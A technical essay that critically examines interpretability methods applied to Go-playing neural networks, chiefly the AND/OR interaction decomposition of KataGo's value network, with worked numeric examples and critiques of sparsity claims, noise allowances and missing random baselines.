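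The players also rated the maps directly, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (perfect). The average was 3.7, between "acceptable" and "good". The paper doesn't state how many players took part or how many positions they rated, and it doesn't mention any decoy maps, such as maps from an untrained network. The 3.7 would be much more informative if players had given such decoys a lower rating, say 2.

Ling and colleagues reply that no exact ground truth exists. Different players analyse the same position differently, and AlphaGo sometimes made moves that existing principles of the game couldn't explain. The researchers expected the maps to come close to human analysis without matching it, because human logic is "usually not the only correct" explanation. Zheng and colleagues, from the same research group, later argued similarly that KataGo's patterns needn't reflect how people understand the game.

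This is a fair defence of a low similarity score, but it weakens the case for the method because it implies that agreement with players can't show that a map is right. There is no human ground truth for what the network computes, but a map can be checked against the network's output on altered boards.

### Nearness built into the method

The maps mostly mark stones near the new move. Because the calculation favours nearby stones, the maps would probably look much the same even if the value network didn't rely on local groups.

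The choice of layers is one reason. If each layer combines 3-by-3 patches, as in AlphaGo Zero, a unit in the first layer can combine stones at most 2 points apart along either axis. The limit is 6 points in the third layer, 10 in the fifth and 14 in the seventh. A stone beside the new one can therefore receive credit at all four layers, but a stone 12 points away can receive it only at the seventh. The network has about 40 such layers. The later ones can combine stones from opposite sides of the board, but the method doesn't measure the new stone's effect there.

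The students add to this because two of the three maps in the final sum cover only the chosen 13-by-13 and 10-by-10 regions, both of which contain the new stone. A stone outside both regions can appear only in the full network's map. The students may also rely more on nearby stones than the full network does, because they learned to predict the result without the rest of the board.

Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. They suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise specific situations instead. This suggests that the network had trouble with some relations between distant stones, but it doesn't show that the network evaluated ordinary positions group by group.

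More recent work on Go also builds in distance. Cerioli and colleagues describe a position as a network of links between chains and areas of the board, partly based on KataGo's ownership map. They multiply the strength of a link by $e^{-d/L_0}$, where $d$ is the distance and $L_0$ sets how quickly the strength fades. This may be a sensible way to describe tension on the board, but the formula partly causes the weaker links at long range, so they can't count as a discovery about KataGo.

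### What the group did next

*Explaining AlphaGo* is now mainly of historical interest because it studied ELF OpenGo, which KataGo has since overtaken. Wu reports that KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo at nine seconds a move, and estimates that KataGo learned about fifty times as efficiently.

Quanshi Zhang, the study's senior author, also changed his approach. A 2021 paper from his Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning in Shanghai uses Shapley values to define interactions between inputs. His group returned to Go in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues removed stones from the input of KataGo's own value network, without using student networks. They called for explanations backed by proofs and experiments "instead of specious intuitive analysis", and didn't cite the 2019 study. Their method starts from the AND interaction, which measures the part of the advantage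 score that appears only when every stone in a set is on the board.

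## AND and OR interactions among stones

For two stones $a$ and $b$, the AND interaction is what they add to the score together beyond what each adds alone:

$$I(ab)=v(ab)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\emptyset)$$

Both $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ include the starting score, so subtracting both removes it one time too many, and the last term adds it back. The interaction is zero if each stone adds the same amount whether or not the other is there.

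For a larger set $S$, the calculation uses every smaller set inside it, with alternating signs:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

A board counts positively if it lacks an even number of the stones in $S$ and negatively if it lacks an odd number. This quantity is also called the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in a 1963 paper on bargaining. Zhou and colleagues apply it to KataGo's advantage score.

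### A three-stone example

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are white, $c$ is black, and a network gives these invented scores:

| Chosen stones on the board | Advantage score | AND interaction of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *c* | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| *a*, *b* | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| *a*, *c* | -0.2 | 0 |
| *b*, *c* | -0.1 | 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The interaction of all three stones is 1.9 - 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.8. All the interactions add up to 1.9, the score of the full position.

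The two white stones are worth little separately, but as a pair they add another 1.0. The black stone helps Black when it is alone, and adding just one of the white stones doesn't change that. When all three are present, White gains a further 0.8. A player might interpret this as $a$ and $b$ together trapping $c$, but that would need its own test.

The 0.8 is also the change in the interaction of $a$ and $b$ when $c$ is added to the board. With $c$ on the board, their interaction is 1.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 1.8, and without $c$ it is 1.0, a difference of 0.8. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023), a technical companion to the Go study, lists this relation among the properties of the AND interaction. (DNN stands for deep neural network.)

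Interactions, like deletion effects, depend on the background stones. If the analyst treats $c$ as a background stone, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is 1.8 for the same network and position, but this value does not show that $c$ is involved.

Whether two stones interact also depends on the scale, and log-odds and probabilities are both valid choices. Suppose two white stones each add exactly 1 to White's log-odds of winning from an even position. Their interaction in log-odds is zero. In probabilities, White's chances go from 50% to 73% with one stone and to 88% with both, so the interaction is about -8 percentage points.

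The formula has a clear advantage over the collaboration maps of Ling and colleagues because it contains no distances or board regions. If the large interactions are between neighbouring stones, the formula didn't cause that result, although the choice of stones might have.

### How Shapley values share the effects

Harsanyi also proved a simple link to the Shapley value: each interaction is divided equally among its stones.

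$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

In the example, $a$ gets its own 0.2, half of the pair's 1.0 and a third of the 0.8, for a total of 0.967. In the same way, $b$ gets 1.067, and $c$ gets -0.4 + 0.267 = -0.133. The deletion effect instead gives every stone the full amount of each interaction it belongs to.

| Stone | Effect when alone | Deletion effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.967 |
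| *b* | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.067 |
| *c* | -0.4 | 0.4 | -0.133 |
| Total | 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The two measures disagree about whether the black stone $c$ helps White because they count the three-stone effect differently. Deleting $c$ leaves White 0.4 worse off, because White loses the full effect of 0.8 and gets back only the 0.4 that $c$ was worth to Black. The Shapley value counts a third of the 0.8, which isn't enough to outweigh the -0.4.

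The group's earlier definition of an interaction was less detailed. In *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) treated a set of inputs as a single unit and subtracted from its Shapley value the values its members would have without each other. For $a$ and $b$ that gives 1.9 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 1.4, which is the pair's 1.0 plus half of the three-stone effect. The researchers pointed out that in larger sets, positive and negative effects can cancel in this total. AND interactions measure each effect separately, but $n$ stones have $2^n$ of them.

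### When either stone is enough

AND interactions describe redundancy clumsily. In the earlier example of a white group with two links to safety, the score is 2 if at least one link is present and -1 if neither is. The AND interactions are 3 for each link and -3 for the pair. The pair's interaction is negative because both links together raise the score by 3 rather than 6, not because the links harm each other.

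An OR interaction describes the same situation directly, because it contributes its effect as soon as at least one stone in the set is present. Its formula is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T),\qquad S\neq\emptyset$$

Here $T$ is the set of stones taken off the board. Zhou and colleagues show that this is the AND formula with "present" and "removed" exchanged and the sign reversed. An OR interaction of 3 therefore means White loses 3 only when every stone in the set is gone.

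For a single stone, the OR formula reduces to the deletion effect. The two links have deletion effects of zero, so their single-stone OR interactions are zero as well, and the pair gets the whole 3:

| Set | AND interactions alone | OR interactions alone |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 0 |
| *b* | 3 | 0 |
| *a* and *b* | -3 | 3 |

If White needs both links, the columns swap. One AND interaction of 3 is then enough, while using OR interactions takes three, with values 3, 3 and -3.

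The number of AND interactions needed to represent an OR relationship grows quickly with the number of stones. Three interchangeable links need seven AND interactions, each with a value of 3 or -3, and ten links would need 1,023. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists such OR relationships among the cases where a network has many large AND interactions. Its example is an image network that recognises sky from any one of several blue patches.

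### Dividing the score between the two kinds

A real position may contain both kinds of relationship, so Zhou and colleagues divide the score of each masked position into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)+p_T,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)-p_T$$

They compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. The numbers $p_T$, one for each masked position, can take any value. A computer adjusts them to make the total size of all the effects, ignoring signs, as small as possible:

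$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{S}|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+\sum_{S}|I_{\text{or}}(S)|$$

Occam's razor is the justification for the procedure. Leaving aside the starting score of -1, describing the two links with AND interactions alone gives effects with a total size of 9, while using a single OR interaction gives a total of 3. No split can have a smaller total, since the effects must account for a rise from -1 to 2. In this case the procedure therefore chooses the OR interaction, which is also how a player would describe the links.

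Minimizing the total size of the effects doesn't always give a unique account of how stones interact. Suppose two white stones each add 1 to the score, independently of each other. The natural account has two single-stone effects of 1. But an AND interaction of 1 plus an OR interaction of 1 between the stones gives the same scores, which are 1 with either stone alone and 2 with both. Both accounts have two effects and a total size of 2, and any mixture of them also has a total size of 2, so the criterion can't determine whether the stones interact. An analyst who looks only at effects involving both stones would find none in the first account and a total of 2 in the second.

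Life and death produces harder cases. Suppose a white group could make eyes in three places, with one white stone in each, and any two of these stones save it. The score is 3 with two or three of the stones and 0 otherwise. Here are three accounts of those scores:

| Account | Effects | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| AND only | 3 for each pair, -6 for all three stones | 15 |
| OR only | 3 for each pair, -6 for all three stones | 15 |
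| Mixed | 3 for each single stone, -3 for the AND of all three, -3 for the OR of all three | 15 |

Fifteen is the smallest possible total, so they tie again. None of them looks much like "two out of three", and the total is five times the amount at stake.

The group has measured this ambiguity in BERT, a language network that was judging whether sentences were positive or negative. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024), Chen, Lou and colleagues ran the minimisation twice, changing only the starting values of the adjustable numbers. The 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. Chen and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone doesn't make an interaction a faithful description of the network, and propose keeping only the interactions that several networks trained for the same task share. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated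 runs for KataGo, so we don't know how many of its interactions would be found again from different starting values.

### The noise allowance

Real networks also produce small irregularities. Suppose the scores in the two-link example are 2.1 with both links, 1.9 with only $a$, 2.0 with only $b$ and -1 with neither. The OR interactions are then 0.1, 0.2 and 2.8. Changing the 2.1 and the 1.9 to 2.0 would restore the single effect of 3, so Zhou and colleagues let the computer adjust each board's score slightly before calculating the interactions. (The minimisation would probably shrink the 3 a little as well, since that also reduces the total.)

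An interaction among $k$ stones combines $2^k$ scores, so independent errors in those scores build up. If the error on each board has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.2 for two stones and about 3.2 for ten. Without correction, the largest sets of stones would look important in almost any noisy network.

The size of the allowance matters, though, because Zhou and colleagues permit changes of up to 0.38 in either direction, enough to move an even position to anywhere between a 41% and a 59% chance of winning. They set this limit at 1% of the average strength of the strongest interactions, calculated without splitting the score. That average must therefore have been about 38, on a scale where 4.6 already means a 99% chance of winning, which shows how much these alternating sums can inflate ordinary differences between boards.

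The allowance has equally large effects in the other direction. If the AND part contains the whole score, shifting each of the 1,024 boards by up to 0.38, with the direction chosen separately for each board, can change the interaction of ten stones by as much as 389. Modest changes to each board can therefore remove very large high-order effects. Li and Zhang suggest instead setting the allowance at 5% of the difference in score between the full position and the fully masked one. By that rule, an allowance of 0.38 would suit a set of stones that changes the score by 7.6.

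### What the arithmetic guarantees

The group calls the large interactions "interaction primitives" and treats them as patterns that the network encodes. One argument for this is that the interactions reproduce the network's score on every masked position. For AND interactions, the score of a board is the sum of the effects of all the sets it contains:

$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}I(S)$$

The interactions add up to the score for any network, because each one is defined as what remains of the score after subtracting the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. In the three-stone example, the board with $a$ and $b$ gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.5 because the interaction of 1.0 was itself calculated as 1.5 - 0.2 - 0.3.

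Random scores can also be decomposed into effects that add up exactly. Suppose a board with two stones is randomly assigned the scores 7 with neither stone, -2 with only $a$, 4 with only $b$ and 1 with both. The effects are 7 for the empty set, -9 for $a$, -3 for $b$ and 6 for the pair, and they add up to 1, the score with both stones. Because the scores are random, the effect of 6 for the pair is not evidence of an encoded pattern between the two stones.

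*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure of AND effects that reproduces the scores in this way, and Li and Zhang prove the same for OR interactions. Both results are correct, but each applies only to explanations that use one kind of interaction. When an explanation can use both, many sets of effects reproduce the scores exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the scores is "not the ultimate guarantee" of a faithful explanation.

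Sparsity could be evidence. It means that a few large effects reproduce the scores almost as well as all of them do, which random scores wouldn't normally allow. But the procedure produces some sparsity by itself. Ten stones give 1,024 boards and 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, counting the empty sets. By a standard result in linear programming, some solution with the smallest total size always has at most 1,024 nonzero effects. So at least half of the effects can be zero even if the scores are random, before the noise allowance removes any more.

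Zhou and colleagues count 80% to 85% of KataGo's effects as negligible, meaning that they don't exceed 15% of the strongest effect. If the strongest is 10, an effect of 1.4 counts as negligible, although it would raise White's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. With this cut-off, more than half the effects would be negligible even if the scores were random. Shuffling KataGo's 1,024 scores among the boards and repeating the whole procedure would show what share to expect from random scores, but Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison.

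Even clear sparsity wouldn't show that a network relies on local groups. A network that added up a fixed value for each stone would have only ten effects for ten stones, which is about as sparse as possible, but it wouldn't represent groups. Whether KataGo relies on groups depends on which stones the large effects join and whether those effects change when the group's situation changes.

### When theory predicts sparsity

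Ren and colleagues tried to show that well-trained networks must have few large AND interactions. Their proof covers inputs of any kind, such as words or parts of an image, and starts from three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than $M$ inputs, where $M$ is smaller than the total number $n$.
- The average score never falls as more inputs are present. Individual inputs may lower the score, but the average over all masked samples with the same number of inputs must not.
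- The score doesn't collapse too quickly under masking. If $\bar u^{(m)}$ is the average gain over the fully masked sample with $m$ inputs present, then for every smaller number $m'$

$$\bar u^{(m')}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p}\bar u^{(m)}$$

With $p=1$, half the inputs must keep at least half of the average gain, and with $p=1.5$, at least 35% of it. In the three language models that Ren and colleagues tested, $p$ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5.

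From these conditions they derive a limit on the number of large interactions of each order $k$. It grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{n^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}$$

Here $\tau$ is the size above which an interaction counts as large, and $\delta$ is a correction that depends on the scores. $\eta^{(k)}$ is the fraction of the interactions' total size that is left after positive and negative effects cancel. If three interactions are 3, 2 and -1, they add up to 4 and their absolute values add up to 6, so $\eta$ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

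Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. The models averaged 29 to 51 large interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible. The calculated limits averaged 184 to 293, so they were correct but loose. The condition on the average score held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences. The other sentences had more large interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still a small share of the possible interactions, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

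### Why Go strains the conditions

In a language or image task, the score usually measures support for the correct answer, and hiding inputs tends to remove evidence for it. In Go, the advantage score measures White's chances, and five of the ten stones in the KataGo study are black, so removing black stones generally raises the score.

The condition concerns averages, so it can hold despite a few opposing stones. In the three-stone example, the average score is 0.03 with one stone, 0.4 with two and 1.9 with all three. The average rises with each added stone, even though $c$ lowers the score on some boards. However, the rise is steep, and the third condition holds only if $p$ is at least 3.8.

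Suppose that each of five white stones adds 1 to the score and each of five black stones subtracts 1.2. Boards with $k$ of these stones then have an average score of $-0.1k$, which falls as stones are added. If the score measured Black's advantage instead, the average would rise. But when stones interact, the average may both rise and fall as stones are added, whichever side's advantage is measured.

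The limit is also much weaker when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. In an imaginary network where white stones add 1 each and black stones subtract 1 each, the single-stone effects cancel exactly and $\eta$ is zero. Because $\eta$ is in the denominator, the limit becomes useless, even though the network has only ten effects. Near-cancellation seems likely in Go, where both sides have equal numbers of stones.

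It isn't clear that high-order interactions are absent. Ren and colleagues set $M$ to 9 in their tests with ten inputs, which excludes only the interaction among all ten. Zhou and colleagues describe the excluded patterns as extremely complex, such as a pattern of more than 70 stones, which a ten-stone experiment can't detect.

Zhou and colleagues write that it is hard to establish whether KataGo's value network fully satisfies the theorem's conditions, so they measure the interactions directly. This is the right approach, because the network could be sparse without meeting the conditions. The evidence for sparsity in KataGo therefore comes from the measurements and gets little support from the proof.

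### The theory since the KataGo study

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), from the same group, is the most substantial recent restatement. Its argument covers AND and OR interactions together and uses only two conditions. The average score must still rise as inputs are added, and it must now rise without sudden changes in how much each further input adds. The argument no longer needs to assume that high-order interactions are absent.

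The tests covered image classifiers, language models and a network that recognises three-dimensional objects. The average number of large effects per sample ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network, out of about 2,000 possible effects in most of the tests. The 100 strongest effects reproduced the scores on all masked samples with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is far better evidence than the matching identity, because 100 effects can't fit a thousand arbitrary scores. The result would be easier to judge next to the $R^2$ of a model that adds up a fixed value for each input variable, which needs only 11 numbers.

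Zhang and colleagues also measured cancellation and found an average $\eta$, this time over all orders together, of 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image networks, so the limit remains useful there. They didn't test a Go network, where $\eta$ could be much lower. They concede that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network computes, which fits the example of a group that needs two eyes out of three.

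Other recent papers mostly take the theory as a starting point. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) both repeat the original three conditions and describe them as common, and the second also sets out to check sparsity in language models. A survey, *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), summarises the group's results without testing them. An independent test on Go would have to report how the average score changes as stones are added, how far the positive and negative effects cancel, and whether the same interactions appear when the minimisation starts from different values.

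## Ten stones in KataGo: the experiment and its results

Zhou and colleagues wanted to extract shapes from KataGo's value network that people could learn and use. This is practical only if a small number of interactions account for the score, and if each interaction joins only a few stones. Most of their experiments test whether KataGo meets these two conditions.

Zhou and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 15 October 2023. By January 2026 they had posted no revised version, and the preprint's record listed no journal or conference. They promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. Zheng and colleagues reused much of the set-up in their paper on coalitions, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They still cite the Go study as a preprint.

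### The set-up

Zhou and colleagues took trained networks from KataGo's public repository and had the program play both sides on a 19-by-19 board. They chose ten stones from each resulting position, five white and five black, and treated the rest as background. They then split the scores of all 1,024 masked boards into AND and OR interactions, which gives 2,046 effects, excluding the empty sets.

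They don't specify which of KataGo's networks they used, how many moves they let it play or how they picked the ten stones. In their own version, Zheng and colleagues stopped the games after 40 moves, and professional players picked ten stones that together formed a "local board state". The board had at most 40 stones by then, so the ten stones were at least a quarter of them.

### Sparse, but with large sets

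In the first results, 80% to 85% of the effects were negligible, leaving roughly 300 to 400 per position that Zhou and colleagues call salient. The cut-off is 15% of the strongest effect in the position, so counts of salient effects are hard to compare across positions. An effect of 1 is salient in a position whose strongest effect is 5, but not in one whose strongest effect is 10. One very large life-and-death effect could therefore make a position look sparser without shrinking its other effects.

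The other condition failed because most of the salient interactions were high-order, meaning they joined many stones. Zhou and colleagues regard such interactions as special shapes that the network has memorised for one game. In their example, three different three-stone interactions from one board also appear on a second board, but an eight-stone interaction doesn't.

But large sets of stones would carry over less often regardless of what the network had learned, because an eight-stone interaction can only reappear on a board that has all eight stones in the right places, and few boards do. To show that the network had memorised a special shape, one would have to place the same eight stones in several different board positions and check whether the effect remains.

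### When one colour outnumbers the other

Zhou and colleagues blame the high orders on the way the score responds to lopsided boards. Let $k$ be the number of chosen white stones left on a masked board minus the number of chosen black stones left. It ranges from -5 to 5, and most boards are close to balanced:

| Difference $k$ | Masked boards with that difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 252 |
| 1 or -1 | 210 each |
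| 2 or -2 | 120 each |
| 3 or -3 | 45 each |
| 4 or -4 | 10 each |
| 5 or -5 | 1 each |

For each difference they averaged the advantage score over all boards and positions, and called the result $A_k$. If every extra stone were worth the same on average, $A_k$ would rise in a straight line. Instead it levels off when one colour far outnumbers the other. (Each end of the curve rests on a single board per position, the one that keeps all five stones of one colour and none of the other.)

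Log-odds have no upper limit, so the scale doesn't force the curve to flatten. The researchers attribute the flattening to bias in the network's output on boards with dissimilar numbers of black and white stones, which are rare in the training data because players take turns.

The training penalty may also contribute. Raising a correct forecast from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds but reduces KataGo's penalty by only about 0.0009 before scaling. Training therefore does little to separate nearly certain wins from even more certain ones.

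An invented example shows how levelling off creates high-order interactions. Suppose a network only counts white stones, and its score rises by 1 for each of the first three and then stays flat. With five white stones, the AND interactions are:

| White stones in the set | Score with those stones | AND interaction of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | -1 |
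| 5 | 3 | 3 |

Up to three stones, the single-stone effects add up to the whole score. The fourth stone adds nothing to the score, so every set of four has an effect of -1, which cancels the extra point. Five stones contain five such sets, which together subtract 5 from the single-stone total of 5 and leave 0. The set of all five therefore has an effect of 3, which brings the total back to the correct score of 3.

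The corrections can be even larger with both colours on the board. If the score equals $k$ from -3 to 3 and is constant beyond that range, the interaction of five white and four black stones is 6, even though no single stone changes the score by more than 1. This imaginary network's score doesn't depend on where the stones are, yet its strongest interactions look like elaborate nine-stone shapes.

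So the diagnosis is plausible, but the mathematical argument for it in Zhou and colleagues' appendix is wrong. They approximate the average score as a constant plus terms proportional to the number of stones and to the square of that number. They then claim that the squared terms can't cancel in the alternating sum, and that interactions therefore grow with their order.

The squared terms do cancel. If the score is the square of the number of stones, it is 0, 1, 4 and 9 for boards with zero to three stones. The three-stone interaction is then 9 - 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 - 0 = 0, and all larger sets also get zero. A curve that bends steadily therefore produces only one- and two-stone effects. High-order interactions require a bend that changes along the curve, like the corner at three stones in the example. A curve that flattens at both ends has such a bend, so the conclusion may still be correct even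 though this derivation is wrong.

### Subtracting the stone count

To remove the levelling-off, Zhou and colleagues subtract a term that depends only on the difference in stones:

$$u(T)=v(T)-a_k$$

They compute the interactions from $u$ instead of $v$. There are eleven terms, one for each difference from -5 to 5. Each starts at the average $A_k$, and the minimisation then adjusts it together with the AND-OR split and the noise allowance. In the counting example, the terms can match the flattened curve exactly. That leaves $u$ at zero on every board, so all the high-order interactions disappear.

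The researchers then tested the method on 50 positions from self-play. More than 90% of the effects were now small. The average strength of high-order interactions fell for both AND and OR, and a typical position had about 100 to 250 salient interactions. (A position with 250 has 12% of its effects above the cut-off, so the figure of 90% presumably describes the positions taken together.)

This clearly improves on the first result on both conditions. But the researchers considered 100 to 250 interactions too many to teach, so they then looked for combinations of stones that several interactions share.

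The correction also changes what the interactions describe. The minimised total excludes the $a_k$ terms, so any part of the score that depends on the stone count can move into them without increasing that total, including the straight part of the curve as well as the flat ends. A white stone whose only effect is to give White one more stone now contributes nothing to the interactions. The corrected interactions therefore show how particular stones matter beyond the count, which is useful for finding shapes. But they can't show that KataGo's full score is simple, because adding the count's influence back would produce high-order interactions again.

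Zhou and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in the scores comes from the count. If the eleven terms explained 90% of the variation across the 1,024 boards, the interactions would describe only the remaining 10%. They also don't make clear whether they fitted the eleven terms once for all positions or separately for each one. If they fitted them separately, the terms for $k=5$ and $k=-5$ could each fit their single board perfectly, whatever its score.

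Zheng and colleagues print the correction with a plus sign. Taken literally, this would double the average influence of the stone count instead of removing it. The plus sign is probably a misprint, but it is hard to be sure without the code.

### Penalising large sets directly

Zhou and colleagues also describe an optional extra step. The minimisation can charge more for interactions of six to ten stones, which make up 386 of the 1,023 sets. The printed objective is

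$$\lVert I_{\text{and}}\rVert_1+\lVert I_{\text{or}}\rVert_1+r\,\lVert I_{\text{and}}^{\text{high}}\rVert_1+\lVert I_{\text{or}}^{\text{high}}\rVert_1,\qquad r=5$$

where each pair of double bars stands for the sum of the absolute values of the effects inside. As written, a high-order AND effect of size 1 costs 6, once in the ordinary total and five times in the penalty. A high-order OR effect of the same size costs only 2. A pair of brackets has probably gone missing, since the text describes a penalty on high orders in general. If the program really used the printed version, though, it would have favoured OR interactions over AND interactions for large sets, and the balance between the two kinds would say little about KataGo.

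It isn't clear whether the results for the 50 positions include this penalty. If they do, the high orders are weaker partly because the penalty was meant to weaken them. The comparison is fair evidence that the method reduces complexity, which is how the researchers present it, but it would be poor evidence that KataGo itself encodes mostly small patterns.

The comparison by order also needs some care, because Zhou and colleagues plot the average strength per interaction and the number of possible sets varies widely:

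| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |

An average strength of 0.1 at order 5 gives a total of 25.2, while an average of 1 at order 10 gives a total of only 1. A plot of averages can therefore make the middle orders look unimportant even when they contain most of the total strength.

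### How sparse would random scores look?

Li and Zhang call the sum that the procedure minimises a Lasso loss, after a statistical method that people often choose because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The linear-programming result implies that at least half of the 2,046 effects can be zero even for random scores.

The 15% cut-off then removes more effects. How many depends on how the sizes of the remaining effects vary, which only a simulation could settle, but two simple assumptions give a rough estimate. Suppose first that the 1,023 remaining effects follow a bell curve around zero. The largest would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, so the cut-off would be at about 0.5 standard deviations, and roughly 39% of the remaining effects would be smaller than that. Together with the zeros, about 70% of all effects would be negligible.

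If their sizes followed an exponential distribution, which has more small values and a longer tail, the largest would be about 7.5 times the average, and about two thirds would fall below the cut-off. About 84% of all effects would then be negligible. The first result for KataGo was 80% to 85%, so it might not differ from what random scores produce.

The corrected result of more than 90% is more impressive, but its baseline could also be higher. Each masked board has its own noise adjustment of up to 0.38 in either direction. For every adjustment that stays below this limit, the procedure can set one more effect to zero. The adjustments could therefore raise the share of zeros well above half, especially if many boards have similar scores.

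Zhou and colleagues report no random baseline for the corrected version either. The best baseline would shuffle the scores only among boards with the same difference in stones. This would keep the levelling-off but remove any connection between the score and particular stones. If 90% of the effects were still small after the shuffle, the sparsity would come from the procedure and the stone count, whereas a fall to 70% would mean that KataGo's scores have structure the count doesn't explain.

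The Go study covers only ten stones, and larger sets would offer a different check. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (2024), a later paper that uses the same kind of decomposition, estimates that the number of salient interactions is on the order of $n^\kappa/\tau$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\tau$ is the cut-off, and $\kappa$ ranged from 0.9 to 1.2 in experiments. If KataGo followed this pattern with the same cut-off, going from ten stones to twenty would roughly double the number of salient interactions, to between 190 and 570, while the number of possible effects would rise from 2,046 to more than two million. The arithmetic sets half of the possible effects to zero, which could not explain why only a few hundred were salient.

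### Noise as another explanation

The high-order interactions could come from noise as well as from levelling off, because noise also builds up in large sets. If the errors on different boards are independent, as Zhou and colleagues assume in their appendix, a ten-stone interaction magnifies them 32 times. Errors of only about 1.2 per board would then be enough to produce a raw effect of 38, the size that the noise allowance implies for the strongest interactions.

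Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two boards that differ by one stone are almost identical inputs, so the network's errors on them are probably similar. An error that all the boards share cancels completely in the alternating sum, and similar errors cancel in part. The true magnification may therefore be well below 32.

Levelling off depends only on the numbers of stones, so it should contribute about the same interaction, with the same sign, to every set of four white and three black stones. Independent noise would scatter the interactions of those sets around zero. The researchers already had the data to find out which of the two causes matters more, by sorting the raw interactions by the number of stones of each colour. They report only the average strength at each order, which ignores the sign.

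The distinction also matters for choosing which interactions to believe. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) labels interactions below the cut-off "noisy patterns", as if noise were always weak. That is reasonable when all the sets are small. But if the error on each board has a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in a nine-stone interaction is about 2.3 before any adjustment, which is larger than a real two-stone effect of 1. A single cut-off between the two would keep the noise and discard the real effect.

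The later work on Go seems to have moved towards this view. On the advice of expert players, Zheng and colleagues left out coalitions of more than six stones, because these often had negligible effects and probably reflected noise.

### A matching test that can't fail

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the corrected interactions reproduce the value network's output. For every masked board, they added up the effects that apply to it and compared the total with the real score. They plotted the real scores in ascending order, with a shaded band for the error, and concluded that the totals match the real scores well.

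As they write the formula, the sum includes every interaction, not only the salient ones. The full set of effects always gives back each board's adjusted score, because the definitions guarantee it. Once the $a_k$ terms are added back, the only remaining differences are the noise adjustments, up to 0.38 for the board itself and up to 0.38 for the board without the ten stones, where the sum starts. The error therefore can't exceed 0.76 for any network. (The printed formula leaves out the $a_k$ terms. Without them the corrected interactions wouldn't match the real scores, so the researchers presumably restored them for the comparison.)

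The claim that the salient interactions alone reproduce the scores needs testing. Using only those interactions would mean discarding at least 1,800 of the 2,046 effects, and even small effects could add up to a lot on the full board, where every effect applies. If 1,800 discarded effects each had 5% of the strongest effect's size and random signs, their sum would typically be about twice the size of the strongest effect.

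The researchers don't give a figure for the error, and their plot averages it over 50 neighbouring boards, which would hide a few large errors. Zhang and colleagues later ran the stricter test on image and language networks, using only the 100 strongest effects. Running the same test on KataGo's 1,024 scores, and comparing the result with a simple model of ten stone values and eleven count terms, would show whether the interactions add anything.

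### Few stones and nearby stones

Even if all these tests came out well and a small number of low-order interactions did explain KataGo's score, that wouldn't show that KataGo relies on local groups, because an interaction's order is the number of stones it joins, regardless of how far apart they are.

If a network's score depends jointly on a stone near the start of a ladder and one near the opposite corner, that is a two-stone interaction across most of the board. But the outcome of a fight in one corner between five white stones and three black ones may change if any of the eight is missing. The network would then need an eight-stone interaction to represent a completely local situation.

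The procedure makes that second case harder to detect. Suppose the corner fight adds 3 to White's score only when all eight stones are present. A single AND interaction of 3 describes this perfectly, but the extra weight on high orders raises its penalty from 3 to 18. A preference for small sets makes sense because the method was designed to find simple shapes that recur in many games. But if a network did treat large groups as units, the evidence would appear in large sets.

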